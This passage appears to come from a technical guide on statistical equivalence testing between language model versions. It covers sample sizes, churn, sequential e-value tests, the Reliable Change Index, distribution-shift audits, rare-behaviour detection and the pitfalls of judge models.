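*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) gives *z* for 80% power as 0.842 if the true difference is clearly not zero and 1.282 if it is zero. When the true difference is zero, the observed difference can be too large in either direction, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side. When the true difference is closer to one edge of the equivalence range, nearly all the risk is on that side. For differences very near zero, using the power formula itself is safer.

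| True difference in warmth | Prompts for a margin of 0.15 | Prompts for a margin of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 1,230 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 8,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | Not equivalent |
| 0.14 | 50,000 | Not equivalent |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size if the true difference is zero. If the versions differ by 0.05, halving the margin from 0.15 to 0.075 multiplies the required sample size by 16, because the distance between the true difference and the margin shrinks from 0.10 to 0.025. The required sample size grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin. If the true difference equals the margin, the chance of passing is at most 5% at any sample size.

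Planning for a true difference of zero is optimistic, because two versions with different weights almost never have identical averages. Allowing for a true difference of a third of the margin raises the requirement from 310 prompts to 500, which is a fairly small addition for the lower risk of failing to show equivalence that exists. A claim that covers several traits needs still more prompts, because every trait has to pass.

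The number of prompts also has to allow for the observed difference varying between samples. If the true warmth difference is 0.06, the analyst needs about 3,100 prompts for 80% power to bring the interval inside a margin of 0.10. About 1,400 would be enough if the new sample also showed a difference of 0.06, but it is as likely to show a larger difference as a smaller one, so 1,400 prompts give a power of only about 50%.

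When scores are badly skewed or the design is complicated, simulation is more reliable than a formula. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* shows how to run the simulation with confidence intervals. The analyst generates many artificial data sets with a chosen true difference and counts how often the confidence interval falls inside the margin.

### Right-or-wrong items and the certification tables

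For right-or-wrong items, the standard deviation depends on churn, the share of items on which the two versions disagree. In August 2026, Singh used this relationship to publish tables of the number of items needed to show that a compressed model is within one, two or three points of its original. The churn rates come from 1,707 published comparisons.

The number of items needed depends on churn, not directly on difficulty. If both versions get an item right, or both get it wrong, the difference is zero however hard the item was. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA contains harder science questions. The original models in Singh's data typically scored 49% on MMLU and 37% on GPQA. But churn was 14% on MMLU and only 4.8% on GPQA, so according to the tables, a two-point margin requires 2,164 MMLU items and 749 GPQA items. Accuracy does limit churn, since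 two versions that each get 95% of items right can disagree on at most 10%.

In an unpaired comparison, difficulty matters more, because the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. MMLU would then need 7,727 items. Across the benchmarks, pairing reduces the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7.

However, the sample sizes in the tables give less than the intended 80% power. Singh assumes a true difference of zero but uses 0.842 in the formula, where the correct value is 1.282 because both one-sided tests have to reject. The paper's appendix correctly justifies the threshold of 1.645 for each test but does not account for needing both to reject. With Singh's constants, *m*/SE is 2.487, so the power is 2Φ(0.842) − 1, or 60%. A developer who runs 2,164 MMLU items on two equally accurate models will fail to show equivalence about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes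 about 39% more items on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Typical churn | Singh's figure for a two-point margin | Items for 80% power | Saving from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 14.7 times |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 9.7 times |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2.3 times |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 3.6 times |
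| All comparisons pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 4.2 times |

After the correction, detecting a difference as large as the margin takes fewer items than certifying equivalence, the reverse of one of Singh's caveats. Detecting a two-point difference on MMLU with 80% power takes about 2,750 items, compared with 3,000 to certify equivalence. The correction doesn't change the savings from pairing, because the same constant appears in both calculations.

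The published figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, which checks only one bound. With 2,164 items, a developer has 80% power to show that compression lowers accuracy by less than two points, provided the true drop is zero. If the true drop is one point, the same test needs about 8,700 items.

A retrained version will probably disagree with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right answers. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired differences was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is accuracy. At 49% accuracy this is 0.25, compared with the 0.14 that Singh found for compressed models on MMLU, and it would raise the number of items needed from 3,000 to about 5,400. Without pilot data, Wang's rule is a cautious starting point, which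 a pilot of a few hundred items can replace with the measured churn between the two versions.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Miller gave a planning formula that separates the variance due to the choice of prompts from the variance due to random answers. If each version answers every prompt *K* times, the variance of the average difference on a prompt is

ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/*K*

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt. For example, the new version might answer more warmly than the old one when the prompt is about bereavement, but less warmly when it is about tax. σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of each version's scores when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. To plan an equivalence test, the analyst uses the square root of the whole expression as the SD in the sample-size formula.

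Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the error from randomness in the answers, while adding prompts also reduces the error from the choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, which uses a 198-question benchmark, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers per question would lower it only to about 6.6.

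If a new prompt costs no more than a repeated answer, the analyst should therefore add prompts. For a fixed total number of answers, one answer per prompt always gives the smallest standard error. Repeats become worthwhile when prompts are scarce or expensive, for instance because an expert has to write each one. The most economical number is then

*K* = √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/ω² × cost of a prompt / cost of one answer from each version)

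Suppose that in the warmth comparison, ω² is 0.27 and the two random variances add up to 0.54, which gives the earlier standard deviation of 0.9. If writing a prompt costs eight times as much as getting and scoring one answer from each version, the best *K* is √(2 × 8) = 4. The variance then falls from 0.81 to 0.405, so the analyst needs about 155 prompts instead of 310. The number of answers doubles, but the total cost falls by about a third.

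Miller gave formulas but did not measure how much repeats help in practice. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between two and four. But the balance depends on the settings. On another coding test, randomness dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions at 0.2. The balance may also be different for warmth and candour than for correctness, so a pilot should include at least two answers per prompt, at the settings users get.

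*Position* (2025) recommends a short first round of sampling, then extra answers for each prompt in proportion to how much its scores vary. Every prompt still counts equally in the final average. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a way of dividing a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of the configurations. The median reduction in width was 31%.

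Regrading the same answer with a judge model helps much less, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the instructions.

### Related prompts

A set of 600 prompts may contain 60 templates with ten paraphrases of each. The required number of prompts then grows by the same formula as for repeated answers, 1 + ρ(*g* − 1), where *g* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. This factor is known as the design effect.

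Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same group raises the number of prompts needed. With ρ at 0.1, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. The warmth comparison would then need about 590 prompts in groups of ten, instead of 310 unrelated ones.

Writing more paraphrases cannot make up for a shortage of templates, because the effective number of independent prompts never exceeds the number of templates divided by ρ. With 30 templates and ρ at 0.1, the limit is 300, which is below the 310 the comparison needs.

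*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model that gets one of them right usually gets the others right too. The correlation between questions that share a rule is about 0.9 and the design effect is about 40, so the benchmark is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, this widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

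As with repeated answers, a paired comparison has to account for correlation, in this case between the differences. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each. For estimating an overall rate, the 2,400 answers carried only about as much information as 407 independent ones. Applying the same correction when comparing the models would have been a mistake, because the shared prompts made the comparison more precise. But the differences can still be correlated. If the new version is colder about bereavement, it will probably be colder in all ten paraphrases of a bereavement prompt.

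### Checking the results before the end

To save money, an analyst may want to test in batches and stop as soon as the 90% interval fits inside the margin. An ordinary TOST is not valid when used this way, because each look at the data is another chance of a false pass. Suppose the true difference in warmth is exactly 0.15, so the versions are not equivalent, and the analyst checks after every 200 prompts up to 1,000. The chance of a false pass is 5% at each look but about 13% over all five. With unlimited looks, a false pass would eventually be certain.

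Giving up early cannot produce a false claim of equivalence. Stopping once the interval reaches a width chosen in advance also carries little risk, because the width reveals little about whether the estimate is above or below the true difference. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian rule of this kind for language models. The rule assumes that the prompts come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the test.

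The simplest way to allow an early pass is to plan the looks and divide the error rate between them. With two looks at 2.5% each, the versions pass if the 95% interval is inside the margin at either look. In the warmth example, this raises the maximum number of prompts from about 310 to about 380. If the versions are equally warm, the test has roughly a one in four chance of stopping halfway.

Analysts who want to check the results at any point during testing can use e-values. Patra and Jha explain an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In a fair game, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to a 5% error rate. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2020) show in *Safe Testing* that analysts can multiply e-values, unlike ordinary p-values,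 across successive batches even if the decision to continue depended on earlier results.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, adapt the method to TOST. The analyst computes one e-value against a difference of −*m* or lower and another against +*m* or higher, and uses the smaller. They also give sequential equivalence tests that remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

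This flexibility need not reduce power. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, prove that for any valid test with a planned sample size, there is a sequential test that gives the same result once the full sample has been collected. How much of the sample the analyst needs depends on the models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation to establish which of 395 models were in the top three, but 31% when it considered only the twenty best. In an equivalence test, the analyst should plan for the full sample when the true difference between versions is close to the margin, because those cases are the hardest.

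## When averages match but individual answers do not

Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average difference, but two versions with the same average can still answer many individual prompts differently. Suppose a new version is warmer than the old one about bereavement and colder about tax by the same amount. If both topics are equally common in the test, its average warmth stays the same and it passes the equivalence test, even though users asking about either topic would get a different tone than before.

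### How opposite changes cancel

Singh's two compressed copies of one model, one made with a method called GPTQ and the other with AWQ, are an example of this. They scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 school maths problems.

| | AWQ copy right | AWQ copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ copy right | 65.2% | 9.1% |
| GPTQ copy wrong | 8.5% | 17.2% |

Switching from the GPTQ copy to the AWQ copy would change 9.1% of answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Churn is therefore 17.7%, about 30 times the net gap. The answers differed on 28.7% of the problems, since two wrong answers can also differ. Singh picked this comparison as an illustration. It is the most extreme of eight, for which the median ratio of churn to net gap was 12.7.

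The 1,707 published comparisons behind Singh's sample-size tables show the same pattern. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model and its original had the same score, but in 128 of these they got different items right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 exam questions, where compression made 34 correct answers wrong and corrected 34 others.

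Newer compression methods cause less churn. Median churn was 13.7% for volunteers' compressed copies of 2023 models and 4.8% for one company's later releases. The net change shrank in proportion, from 2.6 points to 0.9.

However, the ratio of churn to net change is a poor measure because it depends on the number of items. Suppose churn is 12% and compression has no effect on average accuracy. With 200 items, chance alone typically produces a net gap of about 1.7 points, so the ratio is about 7. With 20,000 items, the typical gap is ten times smaller, so the ratio is about 73, even though the models' behaviour has not changed. Singh sensibly recommends reporting churn and net change side by side.

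#### When chance picks the better method

GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model's weights. Singh tested how much the choice of sample matters by drawing five random samples of 128 passages each and giving the same passages to both methods. The experiment covered four models on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight comparisons, which method did better depended on the sample.

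Three of those reversals were on GSM8K, where the average gap between the methods was at most 1.25 standard errors, so 1,000 problems were too few to establish which was better. The two on MMLU are stronger evidence, because that benchmark has about 14,000 questions and changing the sample of text moved scores by at least 5.5 standard errors. Averaging over all five samples gave a more stable ranking, and six of the eight held up when Singh resampled the data.

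Each sample of text produces different weights and therefore a different model version. If a hosting company shows that one compressed copy is equivalent to the original and then repeats the compression, it has to test the new copy.

### Separating real churn from random answers

Some answers would change between runs even if the model version stayed the same. If a version refuses a borderline request half the time, two of its answers to that request will differ half the time. Setting the temperature to zero does not always prevent this. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), two nearly identical runs of a system that writes database queries scored 60.3% and 57.9% at temperature zero, but their results differed on 94 of 401 tasks. The rate of change varies widely between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran a set of models twice and found that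 5.4% of results changed overall, from none for one model to 10.9% for another.

Churn is much higher if any difference in wording counts. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), moving the date in a model's background instructions by one day changed the text of the final answer on a median of 62% of items. An analyst should therefore count the changes that matter for the claim, such as whether the model refused.

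To remove the random part, the analyst can collect two answers per prompt from each version and calculate

excess churn = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) used this method on a question-answering system after the collection of web pages it searches had grown. The model stayed the same, but the calculation works equally well for two model versions. On 400 questions, answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for two answers from the same set-up. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, despite this excess of about 10 points in differing answers.

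Most of the excess came from 40 questions that the system consistently answered one way before the change and another way after it. On 35 of these, none of the answers matched the reference, so the switch did not affect the accuracy score. Measuring churn in correctness would have missed these 35 too, which is a reason to compare the answers themselves as well as their scores.

Excess churn is fairly insensitive to small shifts. For a yes-or-no score, the excess on a prompt equals the square of the change in probability. If the old version refuses a request 50% of the time and the new one 70%, their answers disagree in 50% of pairs. Pairs of answers from the same version disagree 46% of the time, averaged across the two versions. A 20-point rise in the chance of refusal therefore adds four points of churn, and a 10-point rise adds one.

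For graded scores such as warmth, the analyst can subtract variances instead. In the comparison on 400 prompts, removing the random variation in the answers leaves a variance of 0.27, so the true difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.52 points across prompts. If those differences are normally distributed around the average of 0.06, the new version is at least 0.4 points colder on about 19% of prompts and at least 0.4 points warmer on about 26%. The versions still pass with a margin of 0.15, but someone who mostly asks about topics where the new version is colder might well notice the change.

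### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether a patient has really improved or the questionnaire score has just fluctuated. They use the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to language models by treating each test question as a patient and the share of correct answers as its score:

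RCI = (new share correct − old share correct) / *S*

*S* = √(SEM(old)² + SEM(new)²)

SEM is the standard error of measurement introduced earlier, calculated separately for each version. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

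| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| *S* | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Reliably changed, out of all questions | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Questions excluded as always right or always wrong | 52.4% | 67.4% |
| Reliably changed, out of the rest | 44.7% | 85.9% |

Both new versions improved on average, but Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law. The higher overall score would therefore have misled a lawyer deciding whether to upgrade to Qwen 3.

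The excluded questions are those that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. Ten answers are too few to detect a small change on these questions, such as a fall from 99% to 97%. But excluding them removes many of the questions on which the versions behaved alike, so the 86% for Qwen greatly overstates how much of the benchmark changed. The 28% is the better figure for a claim about the whole test.

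Even that figure includes some noise. With these values of *S*, a change of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. But for a question that a version gets right half the time, two sets of ten answers from the same version will differ by two or more about 50% of the time. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses one average level of noise for all questions, including the many at the floor or ceiling that have almost none. Cacioli acknowledges that the index is an approximation here and suggests a model that lets noise vary between questions.

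The largest changes are much stronger evidence of a real difference. Among the 560 Qwen questions that changed reliably, the median shift was 0.9, for example from never correct to correct nine times in ten. An unchanged version would produce a shift that large on at most about one question in 25,000. Real change therefore affected at least half of the 560 questions, which is 280 questions or 14% of the benchmark.

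#### The check against chance

Cacioli also compared the number of changed questions with the counts obtained after shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. Three of the four counts were above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Llama had 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, against a cutoff of 229. Qwen had 306 improvements, against a cutoff of 299, but its 254 deteriorations were not above the 95th percentile.

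The Llama figures are inconsistent. The counts in this check total 591 questions, or 30% of the benchmark, but the reported rate of 21.3% corresponds to 426. The cutoffs also suggest that the shuffling swapped the labels on whole questions, which keeps the size of every change and randomises only its direction. With 560 changed questions, that would give 280 improvements on average and no more than about 299 in 95% of shuffles. Such a check can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that the changes are larger than noise.

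A better check would pool each question's 20 answers and split them at random into two groups of ten. The number of questions that then appear to have changed reliably is the number to expect from two identical versions.

### Comparing whole distributions

Another approach compares the full distributions of scores, regardless of which prompts changed. Two versions can have the same average warmth even if one is always pleasant and the other alternates between gushing and cold. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. If scores below zero are unsafe, about 16% of the first distribution is unsafe and none of the second is.

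#### A test with a tolerance

Richter and colleagues designed a test that raises an alarm when the distance between two versions' score distributions exceeds a tolerance, ε. It uses the betting approach behind e-values:

1. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring tool rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity.
2. A small neural network converts each score into a number, φ, between −0.5 and 0.5. Its training on earlier prompts encourages it to give higher numbers to the old version's scores than to the new version's.
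3. The test multiplies the bettor's wealth, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(old) − φ(new)) / e^ε.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the test concludes at the 5% level that the distance is greater than ε. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the next prompt follows.

The distance is the largest average gap between φ(old) and φ(new) that any network of this type could achieve. Dividing by e^ε accounts for the tolerance, so the bettor's wealth tends to grow only if the gap is larger than ε. If wealth started at 1 and grew by 2% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 150 prompts.

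For the tolerance, the researchers measured how far Llama 3 8B moved under changes they could interpret:

| Tolerance | Change that produced it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7 | Toxicity |
| 0.0072 | Adding worked examples to the prompt | Translation quality |
| 0.076 | Replacing the model with a variant trained to refuse less | Toxicity |

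With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five versions that the researchers had retrained on unrelated tasks, in every run. It detected them less often as the researchers raised the tolerance towards 0.076. With a tolerance of 0.0072, it distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

These tolerances help interpret the distance, but they do not show which distances are negligible. Users may well notice a jump in temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, and a tolerance of 0.076 would by construction accept a variant trained to refuse less. The units are also unstable, because for some retrained versions the estimated distance kept rising as the network trained on more data, up to the full set of prompts. A tolerance therefore has a clear meaning only for a particular network and sample size.

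#### Why silence does not prove equivalence

The null hypothesis of this test is that the versions are within the tolerance, so failing to reject it does not show that they are, just as a non-significant result in an ordinary test does not show that there is no difference.

Richter and colleagues had such a result when they compared translations by two larger models, Llama 3 70B and a 35-billion-parameter multilingual model, using a tolerance of 0.0604. The test detected no difference beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 samples, although the multilingual model's average translation score was 55% higher (0.123 against 0.079). The true distance may have been within the tolerance, which was large, or there may have been too few samples to show that it was greater.

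To show equivalence, the analyst has to reject the null hypothesis that the distance between the versions is at least as large as the tolerance. This is difficult with a neural network, because a network that detects no difference may have missed one. A simpler distance is the largest gap, at any score, between the two versions' shares of answers below that score. With 2,000 independent prompts, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in this gap to 6.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the largest observed gap is two points, the true gap is below 8.6 points, and the versions pass if the tolerance is ten points.

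#### Testing for any difference at all

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether a company that hosts a model is serving exactly the model it advertises. Their null hypothesis is that the company's answers and the advertised model's answers have identical distributions, with no tolerance for small differences. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or word fragment. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the distributions differ. With exact matching, Ning's excess churn equals half the distance that this kind of test estimates.

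With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% to detect compression and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that the answers from 11 services differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

This test suits a customer who paid for a particular model and wants to know whether the host changed it. Like any test of no difference, it is a poor way to decide whether two versions are alike enough. In one setting, it detected an eight-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%.

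The estimated distance is more informative than the verdict. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original (0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance in text need not mean a large difference in quality. For example, two versions can both fail at coding almost every time, one by writing incorrect code and the other by writing gibberish.

Developers who have the weights can compare next-word probabilities directly. They often report KL divergence, but total variation is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' probabilities for each possible next word. Felicio (2026) measured both on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The share of positions at which the most likely next word changed was typically 1.05 times the total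 variation, so a total variation of 0.03 usually means that the most likely word changed at about 3% of positions. KL divergence had no such fixed relationship across models and texts. Neither measure can be used to tell how much the finished answers differ, because one changed word may make no difference or may turn a refusal into compliance.

### Choosing what the margin applies to

An analyst can set a margin on the average, on churn or on a distance between distributions. Each supports a different claim.

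| Margin on | Example of a claim | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Average warmth differs by less than 0.15 points | Opposite changes that cancel |
| Churn | The versions disagree on fewer than 7% of requests | Small shifts on many prompts, and whether the changes do harm |
| Distance between score distributions | The share of answers below any warmth score differs by less than 10 points | Prompts that trade places |

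If a new version refuses medical questions instead of legal ones, its overall refusal rate can match the old version's even though churn, the share of prompts whose outcome changes, is high.

A margin on churn needs only an upper limit, because churn cannot be negative. In the earlier refusal example, the versions disagreed on 56 of 1,000 prompts. The upper end of the 90% interval is about 6.8%, so the versions pass with a margin of 7%. Before choosing the margin, the analyst should measure how often the old version disagrees with itself when run again. If it does so on 4% of prompts, even an exact copy would fail with a margin of 3%.

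Whether averages or individual answers matter more depends on who relies on the claim. A company that has built an automated process around particular answers needs most of them to stay the same, even if the new answers are just as good on average. For a chat assistant, a different joke in the same tone may not be a change of character, so changes in wording matter little and averages for each important topic matter more.

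For safety, the direction of each change matters. If the 1,000 prompts had been dangerous requests, the 25 that only the old version refused would be new failures, and the 31 that only the new version refused would not offset them. The developer should set a separate limit on new failures, after allowing for the old version's own inconsistency.

### Rare behaviour

Margins on churn and on distances can miss rare but serious behaviour, just as a margin on the average can. If a version turns contemptuous in one conversation in 1,000, churn and the share of answers below any given warmth score each change by at most 0.1 percentage points. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

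The usual sample sizes are also too small to detect the behaviour reliably. If contempt appears in one conversation in 1,000, a test with 400 conversations has a 67% chance of containing none. When *n* independent conversations contain no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need about 3,000 conversations with no cases to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, or about 4,700 if one case appeared. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no cases, and at a million conversations a day that limit would still allow up to 100 cases daily.

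If the analyst has some idea of when the behaviour occurs, targeted prompts are far more efficient. Suppose users insult the model in 1% of conversations, and the contempt appears in one in ten of those and nowhere else. The analyst would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but only 29 in which the user insults the model. Targeted prompts will not, however, find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed.

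Scoring errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If only about three of 3,000 conversations contain real contempt, a judge model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations would produce about 30 false flags. Someone has to read the flagged conversations before counting them, and any contempt the judge model overlooks will still be missing from the count.

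## Showing that the test could have found a difference

If a judge model fails to detect most of a new version's contempt, the version looks politer than it is. Any score can have this weakness, and it is especially dangerous for claims of sameness because an insensitive measure makes any two versions look alike. This usually leads to a missed finding in a study designed to detect a difference, but in an equivalence test it leads to the versions being declared equivalent.

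### Noise and insensitivity

Random noise and insensitivity have opposite effects on an equivalence test. Suppose the new version is 0.30 points warmer than the old one, twice the margin of 0.15, and three judge models score the same answers to 400 prompts. The first judge is accurate. The second is right on average but makes random errors large enough to triple the spread of the per-prompt differences. The third compresses the scale, so every difference shrinks to 40% of its true size.

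| | Accurate judge | Noisy judge | Insensitive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported difference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| Standard error | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 90% interval | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0.09 to just under 0.15 |
| Result with a margin of 0.15 | Meaningfully warmer | Inconclusive | Equivalent |

Noise widens the interval, which makes equivalence harder to show. According to Singh, if a judge's errors on the two answers to a prompt are independent, each with variance σ², they add 2σ² to the variance of the difference. Using more prompts averages this noise out but makes an insensitive judge more misleading. With 4,000 prompts, the insensitive judge's interval would run from 0.11 to 0.13, and the versions would easily pass the equivalence test.

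For yes-or-no scores, even random errors shrink the measured difference between versions. Suppose a judge correctly flags 70% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. If the true refusal rate rises from 10% to 13%, the reported rate rises from 11.5% to about 13.5%. The reported rise is only 65% of the true rise, and falls just inside a margin of two points.

A margin from an anchor study gives some protection if the study used the same judge. If the judge compresses every difference, it also compresses the shift that readers notice, so the margin shrinks too. The protection fails if someone later replaces the judge, or if the judge can't detect the particular way the new version differs.

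### What happens when a new judge replaces the old one

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* examines three updates to judge models. The researchers gave successive versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral the same instructions and the same machine-learning research proposals, adapted from conference submissions. Because they fixed the weights, instructions and proposals, any systematic change in the scores came from the judge. To test whether each judge could tell sound proposals from flawed ones, they included 12 of each in a reference set of 48.

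| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between old and new judge | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation between two runs of one judge, old and new | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.34 and 0.76 |

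Two of these three newer judges were more lenient than the old ones, although people often assume that newer judges are stricter. Gemma's fall could be due to chance. In every pair, the old and new judges agreed with each other about the ranking less than either agreed with itself.

The Mistral update was the most serious, because the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal (two of them typically shared only about 5% of their three-word phrases), so someone who checked the judge by reading them would have had no reason to distrust its scores. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas its predecessor had found fewer in the flawed ones (11.7 against 12.5).

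Changing the temperature did not help. Rewording the instructions raised the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old judge's 0.94. The same model could still tell good code from bad. A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on the instructions and the subject as well as the model, and an analyst has to check it for each use.

If a warmth judge collapsed in the same way, giving 93% of each version's answers the same score and the rest a score one point away, the two averages could differ by at most 0.14 points. The estimate would then fall inside a margin of 0.15 however different the versions were.

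### Shifted origin, changed order and lost resolution

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes the Qwen update mainly as a shifted origin, in which scores moved in one direction but largely kept their order. If one judge scores both chat versions, this shift cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other, but it does not cancel if the old judge scored the old version and the new judge scored the new one. For warmth ratings with a standard deviation of 1.2, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations is 0.4 points. A new version that was 0.4 points colder would then appear unchanged, although most readers in the invented anchor study noticed a drop of that size. The analyst can estimate the shift by having both judges score the same set of answers.

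The Gemma update changed how the judge ranked proposals. The new judge scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores. The best linear conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

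If the new judge ranks answers in a different order from the old one, the analyst has to use it to score both chat versions' answers again. If the new judge gives more weight to reassurance and less to practical help, the analyst may find a new difference between the versions or no longer find an old one. The 0.15-point margin also needs a new justification, because 0.15 points may now correspond to a different change in the answers. A different ranking doesn't make the new judge worse. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

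Mistral lost resolution, and recalibration cannot recover distinctions that are missing from the scores. Lost resolution is the most dangerous of these changes for an equivalence claim because it shrinks the measured differences towards zero, even when the same judge scores both versions. The analyst should not use a judge that has lost resolution.

The researchers propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge. The audit first checks for lost resolution, meaning that more than half the scores have one value or the gap between sound and flawed items is below 0.30 standard deviations. It then checks whether the ranking changed more than it does between two runs of one judge, and finally whether the average moved. The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule also worked on a later update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where it correctly identified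 a healthy judge that needed recalibrating. However, the measured shift was 0.45 standard deviations in the audit and 0.73 on a larger set of proposals.

### When the scoring rule changes the result

A scoring rule can be insensitive even when no judge model is involved. The GSM8K maths problems come with two filters for finding the final number in an answer. In an experiment by Singh, the strict filter rejected 617 of 1,000 answers from a small Qwen model because it did not accept a dollar sign before the number. At least 336 of the rejected answers were correct. Switching to the flexible filter raised the model's measured accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same answers.

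Using different filters for two versions could create a large false difference or hide a real one. Using the strict filter for both would be consistent but would make the test less sensitive. If the filter rejected 62% of answers whether or not they were correct, a real fall of five points in accuracy would appear as 1.9 points. And if only the new version stopped writing dollar signs, its measured accuracy would jump although its maths had not improved.

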